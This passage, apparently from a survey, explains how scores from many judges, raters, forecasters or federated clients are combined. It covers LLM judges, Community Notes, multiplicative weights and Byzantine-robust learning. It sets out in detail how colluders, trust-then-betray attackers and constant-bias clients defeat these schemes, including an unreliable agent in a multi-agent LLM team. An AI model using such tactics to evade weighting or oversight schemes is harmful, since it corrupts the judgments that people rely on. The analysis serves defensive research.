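The tables can correct consistent mistakes. If a judge tends to give a 4 when the other judges point to a 5, the method counts that judge's 4 as evidence for a 5. The first guess usually decides which of the mirror-image solutions the method reaches, so the method depends on the majority being right more often than not. It also needs a lot of data, since each judge's table has 25 cells on a five-point scale.

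### AGORA, step by step

Ahn's AGORA needs only five numbers per judge on that scale because it treats the ratings as ordered. Each answer has a hidden quality θ, which averages 0 across answers and has a standard deviation of 1. Judge j gives a score of at least k with probability

σ(αⱼθ − βⱼₖ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The thresholds βⱼₖ describe how strict the judge is, and αⱼ describes how sharply its scores respond to quality. Take a judge whose threshold for giving at least a 4 is 1. If its α is 2, it gives at least a 4 to 27 percent of average answers (θ = 0) and 73 percent of good ones (θ = 1). If its α is only 0.2, the figures are 27 and 31 percent, so a 4 from this judge is very weak evidence of quality.

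AGORA fits the model by an alternation much like Dawid and Skene's:

1. For each answer, compute how probable each of 150 quality levels is, given the scores and the current estimates for the judges.
2. Refit each judge's α and thresholds to those probabilities. A penalty, called a regularised horseshoe prior, pulls α towards zero unless the scores clearly support a larger value.
3. After 12 rounds, take the average quality for each answer and convert it back to the rating scale.

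A judge's influence on the result is roughly proportional to α², so a judge with an α of 2 counts about 100 times as much as one with an α of 0.2. AGORA assumes that the judges are better than chance. It allows only positive values of α, and its code reverses the quality scale if the results correlate negatively with the plain mean.

Having fewer parameters matters most on small evaluation sets. With five judges and a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's tables have 125 cells. With 50 items, 86 percent of those cells have fewer than five observations. The table below gives rank correlations with human ratings for a deliberately uneven panel of five judges. The 50-item figures are averages over 50 random subsets, and WMT22 is a set of 19,725 machine translations.

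| Rule | News summaries (SummEval), 50 items | Dialogue (Topical-Chat), 50 items | Translation (WMT22), 50 items | Translation, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.402 | 0.416 |
| Median | 0.529 | 0.643 | 0.402 | 0.406 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.545 | 0.672 | 0.400 | 0.418 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.529 | 0.678 | 0.399 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.550 | 0.696 | 0.409 | 0.426 |

AGORA came first in every column, but on the summaries the trimmed mean, which learns no weights, achieved most of the same gain over the mean. Across 30 panels of five that Ahn drew at random and tested on 50 items, AGORA's average advantage over the mean was only 0.008 on the summaries, 0.003 on the dialogue and zero on the translations.

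The strongest evidence for learned weights comes from a test that added useless judges. Ahn took random panels of five or seven judges and added up to eight more that gave uniformly random scores. On the summaries, the equal-weight mean fell from 0.536 to 0.436 as the panels became more uneven, and Dawid–Skene fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. On the dialogue, the mean fell from 0.703 to 0.612, and AGORA stayed between 0.689 and 0.712. The mean gives a random judge the same weight as an informative one. The comparison leaves out the median and the trimmed mean, which discard at least some of the random scores. The test also fits AGORA's assumptions exactly, because each random judge errs independently of the others.

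The adversarial test is less informative because it compares only two versions of AGORA, with and without the horseshoe penalty, and gives no figures for the mean or the median. Ahn added two judges that each copied an existing judge's scores but reversed them around the middle of the scale. AGORA's correlation fell from 0.554 to 0.535 on the summaries and from 0.705 to 0.680 on the dialogue. Without the horseshoe penalty, it fell further, to 0.527 and 0.663.

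The plain mean might have worked reasonably well under this attack. A reversed copy exactly cancels the judge it copies, so if the two adversaries copied different judges, the mean would rank the answers in the same order as the average of the other three judges. The attack would remove two judges' influence on the ranking but would not push the ranking in the wrong direction.

### Two judges who copy a coin flip

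Dishonest sources can do more damage by agreeing with each other. Suppose three honest judges are each independently right 70 percent of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions. Two colluders know nothing about the answers, and both report the same coin flip.

Two honest judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.49 + 0.09 = 58 percent of the time. An honest judge and a colluder agree half of the time, and the colluders always agree with each other. The average agreement with the other four judges is therefore

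honest judge: (0.58 + 0.58 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.54

colluder: (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

Any rule that gives more weight to judges who agree with the rest will favour the colluders.

| Rule | Weight of each honest judge | Weight of each colluder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 65.8% |
| Weights equal to average agreement | 0.54 | 0.625 | 65.8% |
| Weights equal to agreement above 50 percent | 0.04 | 0.125 | 50% |
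| Dawid–Skene, simplified | 0 | all the weight | 50% |
| Log-odds weights from the true accuracies | 0.85 | 0 | 78.4% |

The majority vote is also less accurate than a single honest judge, because the colluders win whenever even one honest judge errs in their direction. But the honest judges still win when all three agree, whereas under the more aggressive learned weights the coin decides every case.

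A simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates one accuracy per judge and always picks the most likely answer, reaches this result in two rounds. The first guess is the majority vote. The colluders match it 81.5 percent of the time and the honest judges 68.5 percent, which gives log-odds weights of 1.48 and 0.78. The two colluders have a combined weight of 2.97 against 2.33 for the three honest judges, so the second guess matches their coin flip on every question. The colluders then appear to be right 100 percent of the time and the honest judges 50 percent, and nothing changes after that.

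The full method keeps probabilities instead of picking one answer, but it has the same problem, because the wrong explanation fits the votes better. Independent guessers would disagree on half of the questions, but the colluders never disagree. On average, each new question multiplies the odds of the wrong explanation over the true one by about 1.9. After 20 questions, the votes favour the wrong explanation by about 500,000 to one, so collecting more votes raises the probability the method assigns to the wrong answer.

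If each dishonest judge flipped its own coin, its average agreement would be 0.5, and weighting by agreement would correctly favour the honest judges. This is why AGORA did so well with random judges. Its success there gives no reason to expect it to withstand dishonest judges who coordinate.

### Community Notes

Agreement also decides which fact-checks appear on X. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm in the United States. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published code with simulated ratings.

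The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, and fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of political or other bias. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product fᵤfₙ is positive and explains some of the approval. A note that people on both sides like must therefore get its good ratings from iₙ. The basic rule is to publish a note if its estimated iₙ exceeds 0.4 and its estimated fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

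A filter then assigns each rater a crude learned weight of one or zero. It removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions, so a rater's weight depends on agreement with results that the rater helped to produce.

Truong and colleagues had to simulate the ratings because nobody knows which real notes are truly helpful or which real raters are dishonest. Each simulated data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater and the proportions of good and bad ratings followed the pattern in X's data. The raters otherwise behaved as the algorithm assumes, which should have made its task easier.

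In a small test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it missed 30 to 40 percent of them even when every rater was honest. The researchers then added bad raters who, without coordinating, rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When bad raters made up no more than about 10 percent of all raters, the filter removed most of them. At about 12 percent, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

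A coordinated group that attacked only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20 percent of the raters to suppress all the helpful notes on that side. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. This share fell to as little as 5 percent in some simulations where honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their slant.

Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter. Once there are enough bad raters, they shift the outcomes, and the filter no longer flags them as outliers. In the coordinated attacks, it also removed more honest raters than bad ones. But switching the filter off in a supplementary test left the error rates largely unchanged, so its failure may be more a symptom of the collapse than the cause.

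The researchers did not test a fixed rule on the same data, but a rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that a majority vote would have resisted this attack better. About nine in ten honest raters would approve of a note that only just meets the standard for helpfulness. With 12 percent bad raters, approval would fall to about 83 percent, still a large majority. However, about 40 percent of the notes published by a majority vote would be below the standard. On a polarised platform, a majority vote would also let the larger side decide, which is the problem the bias term addresses.

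All the bad raters are simulated, so the study does not show how many real ones exist on X or how they behave. It used the code and data that X released on 27 June 2025, and later changes to the algorithm could move the thresholds.

### Honest judges with the same bias

Even sources that are not adversarial can agree because they share a bias. Suppose two AI judges reward quality and length equally, while a third rewards only quality. Quality and length vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and each judge's score includes independent noise with a variance of 1. The third judge is the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, compared with 0.58 for the other two. But its average correlation with the other judges is only 0.41, while each of the others averages 0.54, because they both reward length. Weighting by agreement would therefore reduce the influence of the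 most accurate judge.

A tendency to approve of everything has a similar effect. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then checked all the comments. Human experts checked the comments by six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of them invalid. Most of the 14 models approved more than 96 percent of the valid comments but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones.

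On these figures, a judge that approved every comment would be hard to detect. It would agree with a typical judge 94 percent of the time, whereas two typical judges with independent errors would agree only 90 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5-Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5 percent) but rejected more valid ones, and it would agree with a typical judge only 79 percent of the time. Dawid and Skene's error tables count a judge's mistakes on invalid comments separately, so they could in principle identify the judge that approves everything, but only if the judges' mistakes are independent.

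In practice, the sources' errors are often correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested juries that asked the same model several times and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, the error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By Kish's measure, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. A formula that assumed independence predicted the juries' accuracy with a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for one that included the correlation.

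Such high correlations are unsurprising when one model casts all the votes, but juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict. If a panel contains several versions of one model, their votes may therefore be correlated like those of colluding sources, even though no one arranged it. The smallest Qwen3 model also violates the other assumption, because 46.3 percent accuracy is no better than guessing between two answers.

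### Separating quality from what else the judges share

If judges share both a sense of quality and a bias, one solution is to model the two separately. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and several hidden *confounders*, such as length or style, that influence many judges at once. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from a few broad factors that affect most of the panel.

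It must then identify which factor is quality. One version, CARE-SVD, picks the strongest factor, because quality should influence more judges more strongly than any bias does. Another, CARE-Tensor, compares three groups of judges whose errors appear independent, but it still uses the strongest shared factor to label its results.

The table gives the accuracy of several rules on six tasks with two possible answers. Each panel had 11 to 20 small language models.

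| Data set | Majority vote | Mean | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

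Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on three data sets and lost on the other three. On the two PKU sets, it fell by about 15 points, to not much better than guessing. A large group of judges agreeing about something other than the correct answer could explain this, although Zhao and colleagues do not test that explanation. CARE-Tensor beat both fixed rules on all six data sets, but CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three. A designer without labels would not know which version of CARE to choose.

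On a collection of peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE-SVD set aside had a 0.49 correlation with review length, so the method seems to find plausible biases. However, if length had been the strongest factor, the method would have misidentified it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

No amount of ordinary data can remove the risk entirely. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple case in which quality and a bias each affect the judges' scores in a distinct pattern, and the two patterns are equally strong. Swapping the patterns, or blending them by a rotation, leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited scores aren't enough to tell which pattern comes from quality. If the patterns differ in strength, the scores are enough to identify them, but someone still has to decide which one comes from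 quality.

### Trusted labels

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains that the same ambiguity arises with dishonest raters. If fewer than half of the raters are honest, the dishonest ones can behave exactly as honest raters would if the items were shuffled. The two groups are then equally consistent internally, and only outside information can distinguish them.

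One solution is for the person in charge to rate a few items personally. If at least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, they will form a group with similar opinions. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, however many raters there are, so the person in charge can compare each large group's opinions with those few ratings and keep the group that matches best.

Two raters in a large crowd rarely rate the same items, so the algorithm cannot compare raters directly and instead looks for a few shared patterns of opinion that would explain all the ratings together. It also limits how many items each rater can recommend, because otherwise a spammer who gave half of the items top marks would have more influence than an honest rater who approved only the best tenth.

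To find the best fraction β of the items with an average loss of quality of at most ε, the theorem requires a number of ratings per rater proportional to

1 / (βα³ε⁴).

The number of trusted ratings needed is proportional to 1 / (βε²), up to a logarithmic factor, and α affects it only through that factor. Neither this number nor the work required from each rater grows with the size of the crowd. Halving the tolerance ε requires 16 times as much work from each rater and about four times as many trusted ratings.

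The guarantee is theoretical. If 30 percent of raters are reliable and the goal is to find the best tenth of items with a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 3.7 million ratings per rater, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this part of their bound can probably be improved, but that the number of trusted ratings is close to the minimum. The theorem also assumes that the reliable raters make independent errors and rank items roughly as the person in charge would.

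In the coin-flip example, a handful of labels would be enough to expose the colluders. The learned weights imply that the colluders are always right, but coin flips would answer five labelled questions correctly in a row only 3 percent of the time. However, the designer has to use the labels to choose between the competing explanations, as Steinhardt and colleagues do. Adding five labelled questions to 1,000 unlabelled ones and rerunning Dawid and Skene's method would probably fail. The method would treat the colluders' known mistakes as rare slips, because their perfect agreement on the unlabelled questions would far outweigh them.

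Jain and colleagues used labels to correct the judges that approved too much. They wanted to estimate g, the share of a model's comments that are valid. If a judge approves a fraction v⁺ of valid comments and rejects a fraction v⁻ of invalid ones, the share of comments it approves is

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻).

Labelled comments are used to measure v⁺ and v⁻, and the equation then gives g for a new model. With a single judge, the correction is very sensitive to errors in P. If v⁺ is 0.96 and v⁻ is 0.25, an error of one percentage point in P becomes an error of almost five points in g. The researchers therefore fitted all 14 judges and all 14 comment-writing models together.

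They compared this with several voting rules on the six models whose comments had human labels.

| Method | Largest error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing badly formatted outputs | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four of the 14 judges, after repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 points |

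Missing outputs caused much of the majority vote's error but affected the veto much less. The veto is almost a fixed rule, but it too needed labels, because the researchers chose its threshold of four by checking which threshold worked best.

The veto's low error was also partly luck. It still approved 69 percent of the invalid comments, but it rejected 4.5 percent of the valid ones, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled because invalid comments were rare. If 30 percent of a new model's comments were invalid, the veto would overestimate the share of valid comments by almost 18 points at the same error rates. The regression can account for such a change if v⁺ and v⁻ are the same for every model whose comments the judges check.

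Five sets contain roughly 5,000 comments, and the researchers spent an estimated 200 hours labelling five of the six. Fewer labels might be enough, since AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the research centre's project page, reports that the regression beat every voting rule even with the smallest amount of labelled data tested.

### Controlled edits

VoirDire gets its outside information by editing the answers. For each type of suspected bias, it makes copies that should be just as good as the originals but differ in length, formatting or order. The same judges score both versions, and any difference in score must then come from bias or noise.

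In the example of the three judges, adding one standard deviation of length would raise the first two judges' scores by one point each and leave the third judge's unchanged. VoirDire would therefore penalise the weights w₁ and w₂ in proportion to (w₁ + w₂)², which moves weight to the third judge. More generally, it looks for weights that make the combined score vary a lot between different answers but very little between an answer and its edited copy. It also shrinks the patterns of variation that the edits produce before combining the scores.

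Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 data sets with 32 edited pairs per type of bias. It beat the best competing method on 11 of them, reducing error by an average of 7.4 percent on rating tasks and raising accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on tasks with two possible answers. In the same tests, both versions of CARE did worse than a majority vote on two of the six two-answer tasks.

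The method also reduced sensitivity to the biases it targeted. Adding emojis and decorative formatting to answers shifted the mean of the judges' scores by an average of 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.42 for CARE-SVD and 0.30 for VoirDire. The majority vote shifted by 0.92 points, so a fixed rule was again the most sensitive of the four.

VoirDire makes its edited pairs without trusted answers, but Shin and Sala used a labelled validation set to choose the types of edit and tune the method, so part of its advantage may come from those labels. The edits must also leave quality unchanged, which is difficult to guarantee when a language model rewrites the text. If a shorter version loses a useful detail, a judge that correctly lowers its score will look biased and lose weight.

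## Weights updated from each source's track record

A few trusted labels can expose colluding judges, and some systems receive such labels continually. The next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, and a test suite shows whether a program works. A system that learns the right answer after every round can track each source's accuracy and adjust the weights accordingly.

### Multiplicative weights and regret

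Under the standard method, *multiplicative weights*, every source starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the system multiplies each source's weight by

exp(−η × loss),

where the loss runs from 0 for a perfect report to 1 for the worst possible one, and η (eta) is a learning rate chosen by the designer. With η at 0.5, a complete miss cuts a source's weight by 39 percent. The system divides the weights by their total before combining the next reports.

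*Regret* is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single source, which nobody can identify until the end. For N sources and T rounds, a suitable η keeps the regret below

√((T/2) ln N).

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. Let L be the system's total loss, counting each round as the weighted average of the sources' losses. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that after T rounds the sum is at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It must also be at least the weight of the best source, which is exp(−ηL\*) if that source's total loss is L\*. Taking logarithms of both gives

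L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound.

With three judges, the bound on total extra loss is 7.4 over 100 rounds and 74 over 10,000, so the bound per round falls from 0.074 to 0.0074. The proof assumes nothing about how the losses arise, so they may drift, jump or be chosen by an adversary who knows the weights.

Frozen weights have no such guarantee. If judge A, with its frozen weight of 2/3, becomes wrong in every round while B and C are always right, the frozen weights incur a total loss of about 667 over 1,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights that start out equal incur a loss of at most 23.

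### What low regret leaves open

The bound is relative to the best source, so if every source is bad, the system may be almost as bad. It also does not guarantee that the system will beat that source. The plain mean of several independent judges is often more accurate than any of them, but multiplicative weights tend to concentrate on whichever has the best record, which loses some of that benefit.

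Low regret doesn't guarantee a quick recovery after a change, either. Suppose source A is always right for 500 rounds while source B is wrong in half of them, and then for another 500 rounds A is always wrong and B always right. B starts the second half 250 errors behind, so the system mostly follows A's wrong answers for about 250 rounds. Its regret is still only about 10, because B, the better source over the whole period, also made 250 errors. The COVID-19 forecasters who fell from best to worst within weeks caused a similar problem, although the Hub's method looked back only 12 weeks.

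Regret adds up losses with equal weight on every round, so failing to forecast a hurricane counts no more than failing to forecast a shower unless the designer makes the loss larger for high-stakes events.

### Earning trust and spending it

An attacker can exploit this by behaving well until it has enough weight to do serious damage. With η = 0.5 and two sources, suppose the honest source errs 10 times over 100 rounds and the attacker never does. The attacker's weight is then e⁵, or about 148, times the honest source's, which gives it 99.3 percent of the total. It loses its lead only after making ten more errors than the honest source in later rounds.

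The table shows the total loss if the attacker now lies in every round while the honest source is always right. Each source answers yes or no, and the loss in each round is the share of weight on the wrong answer.

| Number of lies | Loss under multiplicative weights | Loss under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 5 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 50 |

Multiplicative weights do worse when the betrayal is short and far better when it is long. The total damage levels off at about 10.5, close to the 10 errors that the attacker avoided while earning its lead. The regret bound limits the damage to roughly the size of that lead. But the attacker can earn the lead on routine questions and then mislead on the ten that matter most to it.

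### The best strategy for a liar

Truong and Kiyavash (2013), in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*, first asked how a malicious source should behave against a system that weights sources by their track records. If the system measures its loss logarithmically, the source's best strategy is to lie at every step. A confident wrong answer adds so much loss under this measure that the immediate damage outweighs the source's lost credibility.

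*Optimal Attack Strategies Against Predictors* (Truong, Etesami and colleagues, 2018) studies the absolute loss used in the table, with two sources and an attacker who values early damage more than later damage. It proves that the attacker's best strategy is to tell the truth until its weight reaches a threshold and to lie afterwards.

Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, dropped the discounting and studied an attacker who must fix its whole plan in advance. The honest source is right with probability μ in each round, and the attacker knows every outcome. Over many rounds, lying every time does nearly as much damage as the best possible plan, and the system's loss is about 1 − μ per round under either.

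They conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, since even a naive liar does about as well as a clever one. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same result, and theirs is more convincing. The system would have a loss of 1 − μ if it followed the honest source alone, so the attacker adds almost nothing. If each error divides a source's weight by e, a constant liar adds less than one round's loss in total.

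An attacker who can react to events does more harm. Bayraktar and colleagues describe a simple strategy in which the attacker's weight alternates between two levels. The attacker lies while its weight is at the higher level, and loses weight as soon as the honest source is right. It then tells the truth until the honest source errs, which restores its weight.

With μ at 0.9, η at 0.5 and equal starting weights, the attacker's share of the weight moves between 50 and 38 percent, and the system loses 0.111 per round instead of 0.100. The attacker does more damage than the honest source only because it chooses when to lie. It lies in 10 percent of the rounds, as often as the honest source errs, so the two have equally good records in the long run.

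A harsher penalty for errors makes this worse. If each error cut a source's weight to 1 percent of its previous value, the same strategy would cause a loss of 0.144 per round. The attacker would have only about 1 percent of the weight while it told the truth, so its correct answers would hardly reduce the loss when the honest source erred. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can cause a long-run loss of more than 1 − μ² per round, which is 0.19 here. When η is 0.5, the regret bound is tighter, at 0.1 + η/8, or 0.1625. A smaller η helps in a long game because it shrinks the η/8 term. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that an adaptive version of the algorithm is asymptotically optimal for the forecaster.

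Etesami and colleagues showed how to compute the best reactive strategy efficiently. In their simulations, its advantage over fixed plans grew with the number of rounds. However, all of these results assume that the attacker knows a great deal. An attacker that knew nothing about an arbitrary sequence of outcomes could do no better than guess at random.

### Sources that want more weight

A source may also misreport without meaning harm, because weight brings reputation or income. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, cite FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose business. They also mention the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasts, which may report a 5 percent chance of rain as 25 percent because people dislike being surprised by rain.

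Whether honesty pays depends on how the system measures errors. Suppose a source believes that an event has probability b and reports p. Under absolute loss, its expected loss is

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b).

This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always 0 or 1. A source that thinks the event has a 49 percent chance should report 0. If a second, equally weighted source is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the two reports average 50 percent, even though the sources' beliefs average about 75 percent.

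If a source believes an event has probability b and reports p, its expected quadratic loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest at p = b. Quadratic loss is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a source does best in expectation by reporting its true belief. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that sources who want to maximise their expected weight will be honest exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a group of sources also cannot raise its total expected weight by misreporting together.

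Quadratic loss therefore solves the problem for a designer who is willing to be evaluated by it. A designer who cares about absolute loss, the main measure in FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings, has to update the weights with some other score that is proper. One candidate is the spherical score, which gives a source p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it assigned probability p to the outcome that occurred.

The table compares the worst case for several rules over many rounds. Each number is the system's total loss divided by the loss the best source would have had if it had reported its true beliefs.

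| Rule, under absolute loss | Behaviour of the sources | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority, standard update | Honest | At most 2 |
| Weighted majority, standard update | Misreport to gain weight | At least 4 |
| Weighted majority, spherical update | Honest, because honesty pays | Between 2.2 and 3.41 |
| Randomised rule, update based on the Brier (quadratic) score | Honest, because honesty pays | At most 2.62 |

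The standard randomised rule would bring the ratio down to 1 if the sources were honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no rule can achieve this when the sources want weight, whether or not the rule rewards honesty. In their simulations, the rules that reward honesty had substantially lower regret than the standard ones.

Their model assumes that a source cares about its raw weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that a source should care about its share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight would leave each source with the same influence. Under this assumption, even quadratic loss no longer guarantees honesty.

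For example, nine of ten equally weighted sources might report that an event has no chance of happening, while the tenth believes the chance is 50 percent. If the event happens, the nine lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the tenth keeps becomes a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore gains by reporting a chance above 50 percent. If η is 0.5 and the update multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, as a common version does, its best report is about 62 percent.

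Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by treating the weights as money in a betting pool. In each round, every source stakes a fraction η of its share πᵢ, and the pool pays out according to how each source's loss ℓᵢ compares with the weighted average ℓ̄. The new share is

πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)).

The shares still add up to one without being rescaled, and a source's new share is a linear function of its own loss. If the loss comes from a proper scoring rule, a source maximises its expected share by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) makes the more general point that updates linear in the loss make sources honest, unlike typical online learning updates.

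The betting rule's regret is at most 2√(T ln N). This bound grows at the same rate as the earlier one but is about 2.8 times as large. On data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, the rule's regret was almost identical to the classic version's. The rule falls short of the best classic method for quadratic loss, whose regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

The proof that sources will report honestly covers only those that look one round ahead. For sources that plan further, Freeman and colleagues offer another rule, ELF-X, which rewards honest reporting, but they show only in simulations that its regret diminishes. Neither rule deters the attacker who gained a 148-fold lead, because that attacker wants weight only to use it in an attack.

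### Training a model across many clients

In *federated learning*, clients such as hospitals train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each client uses its own data to compute an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. A *Byzantine* client may send anything, either because of a fault or on purpose.

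Since an average offers no protection against such a client, researchers have proposed many robust fixed rules. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides software for testing rules such as the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and MultiKrum, which favours updates close to their neighbours. How well such a rule works depends heavily on the attack. In one test, with ten honest clients, two Byzantine ones and very different data at each client, the trimmed mean withstood one attack but did worse under two others. González and colleagues therefore recommend judging each rule by its worst result across a set of attacks.

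These rules ignore earlier rounds, so a small distortion repeated in every round can get past them. Suppose honest updates to one parameter are normally distributed around the right value with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth of the clients are Byzantine, and all of them report a value one standard deviation too high. They don't stand out, because 16 percent of honest updates are higher. Yet with many clients, they shift the median by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the mean.

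Over 1,000 rounds, random errors of 0.32 standard deviations would mostly cancel, adding up to about 10 standard deviations, whereas a constant push of that size would add up to about 320. In real training, the honest updates would counteract the drift, so the model would settle some distance from the best solution. Karimireddy and co-authors pointed out this weakness of rules without memory in 2021.

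One remedy is *local momentum*, in which each client sends a running average of its updates. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) weights the previous average at 90 percent and the new update at 10 percent. If the noise is independent from round to round, this reduces its standard deviation to 0.23 of its original value but leaves a constant push from the Byzantine clients unchanged. Those clients are then 4.4 standard deviations from the right value, where a robust rule can recognise them. Pushing less would make them harder to recognise but would also reduce the damage they do.

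PRODIGY gives each client a new trust score in every round. One part rewards updates that are fairly close to the others. The second part penalises a client whose nearest neighbours are suspiciously alike, since honest clients with different data rarely send near copies. The penalty addresses the weakness of weighting by agreement, which favours judges who copy the same coin flip. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine and that the server knows how many there are. Ergisi and colleagues report that it kept working in some settings where other robust rules failed. However, colluders who added a little random variation to their copies might be harder to catch.

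Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, go further and learn the weights together with the model. They argue that existing robust methods remove suspected attackers and then weight everyone else equally, which can leave some kinds of data underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, repeats the following steps:

1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns its *gradient*, the direction in which its own loss rises fastest.
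2. The server makes a provisional new model with the current weights and sends that out too.
3. Each client returns its loss on the provisional model and a new gradient.
4. The server raises the weight of clients whose first gradient points the same way as the weighted average of the new ones, and lowers the weight of clients that report a high loss.
5. It keeps the s largest weights, sets the others to zero, and adjusts the rest so that they sum to one and none exceeds a cap t.
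6. It updates the model using the first gradients and the new weights.

To choose s and t, the designer needs a rough estimate of how many clients might be Byzantine. With ten clients and up to four attackers, setting s to 6 and the cap t to 1/6 gives six clients equal weight and excludes the rest. A looser cap lets the method learn unequal weights but also gives attackers more room. Because a Byzantine client can report any loss, including a very low one, four attackers could in principle take all the weight under a cap of 1/4, compared with two thirds under a cap of 1/6.

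In one test on images of handwritten digits, 40 percent of the clients were malicious and sent inverted gradients. The honest clients' weights soon settled at stable values, while the attackers' weights stayed low. FedLAW should detect inverted gradients fairly easily, since the fourth step compares directions. The full evaluation covered five types of attack and two data sets. Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW consistently outperformed existing robust methods, especially when clients' data differed greatly and many clients were malicious. FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients for each update instead of one, but they found that it reached higher accuracy than the other methods within the same number of exchanges.

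### Credibility scores for language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents have the same problem when some members are unreliable. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score that starts at a default value such as 0.5 and changes after each question. The update multiplies the score by

1 + η × contribution × reward.

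The reward runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the quality of the team's final answer. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer. If η is 0.2 and the team gives ten answers in a row that each earn a reward of −1, an agent with a contribution of 0.5 each time keeps 35 percent of its score, while one with a contribution of 0.1 keeps 82 percent. An honest agent that the others ignore therefore loses little of its score when the team answers badly.

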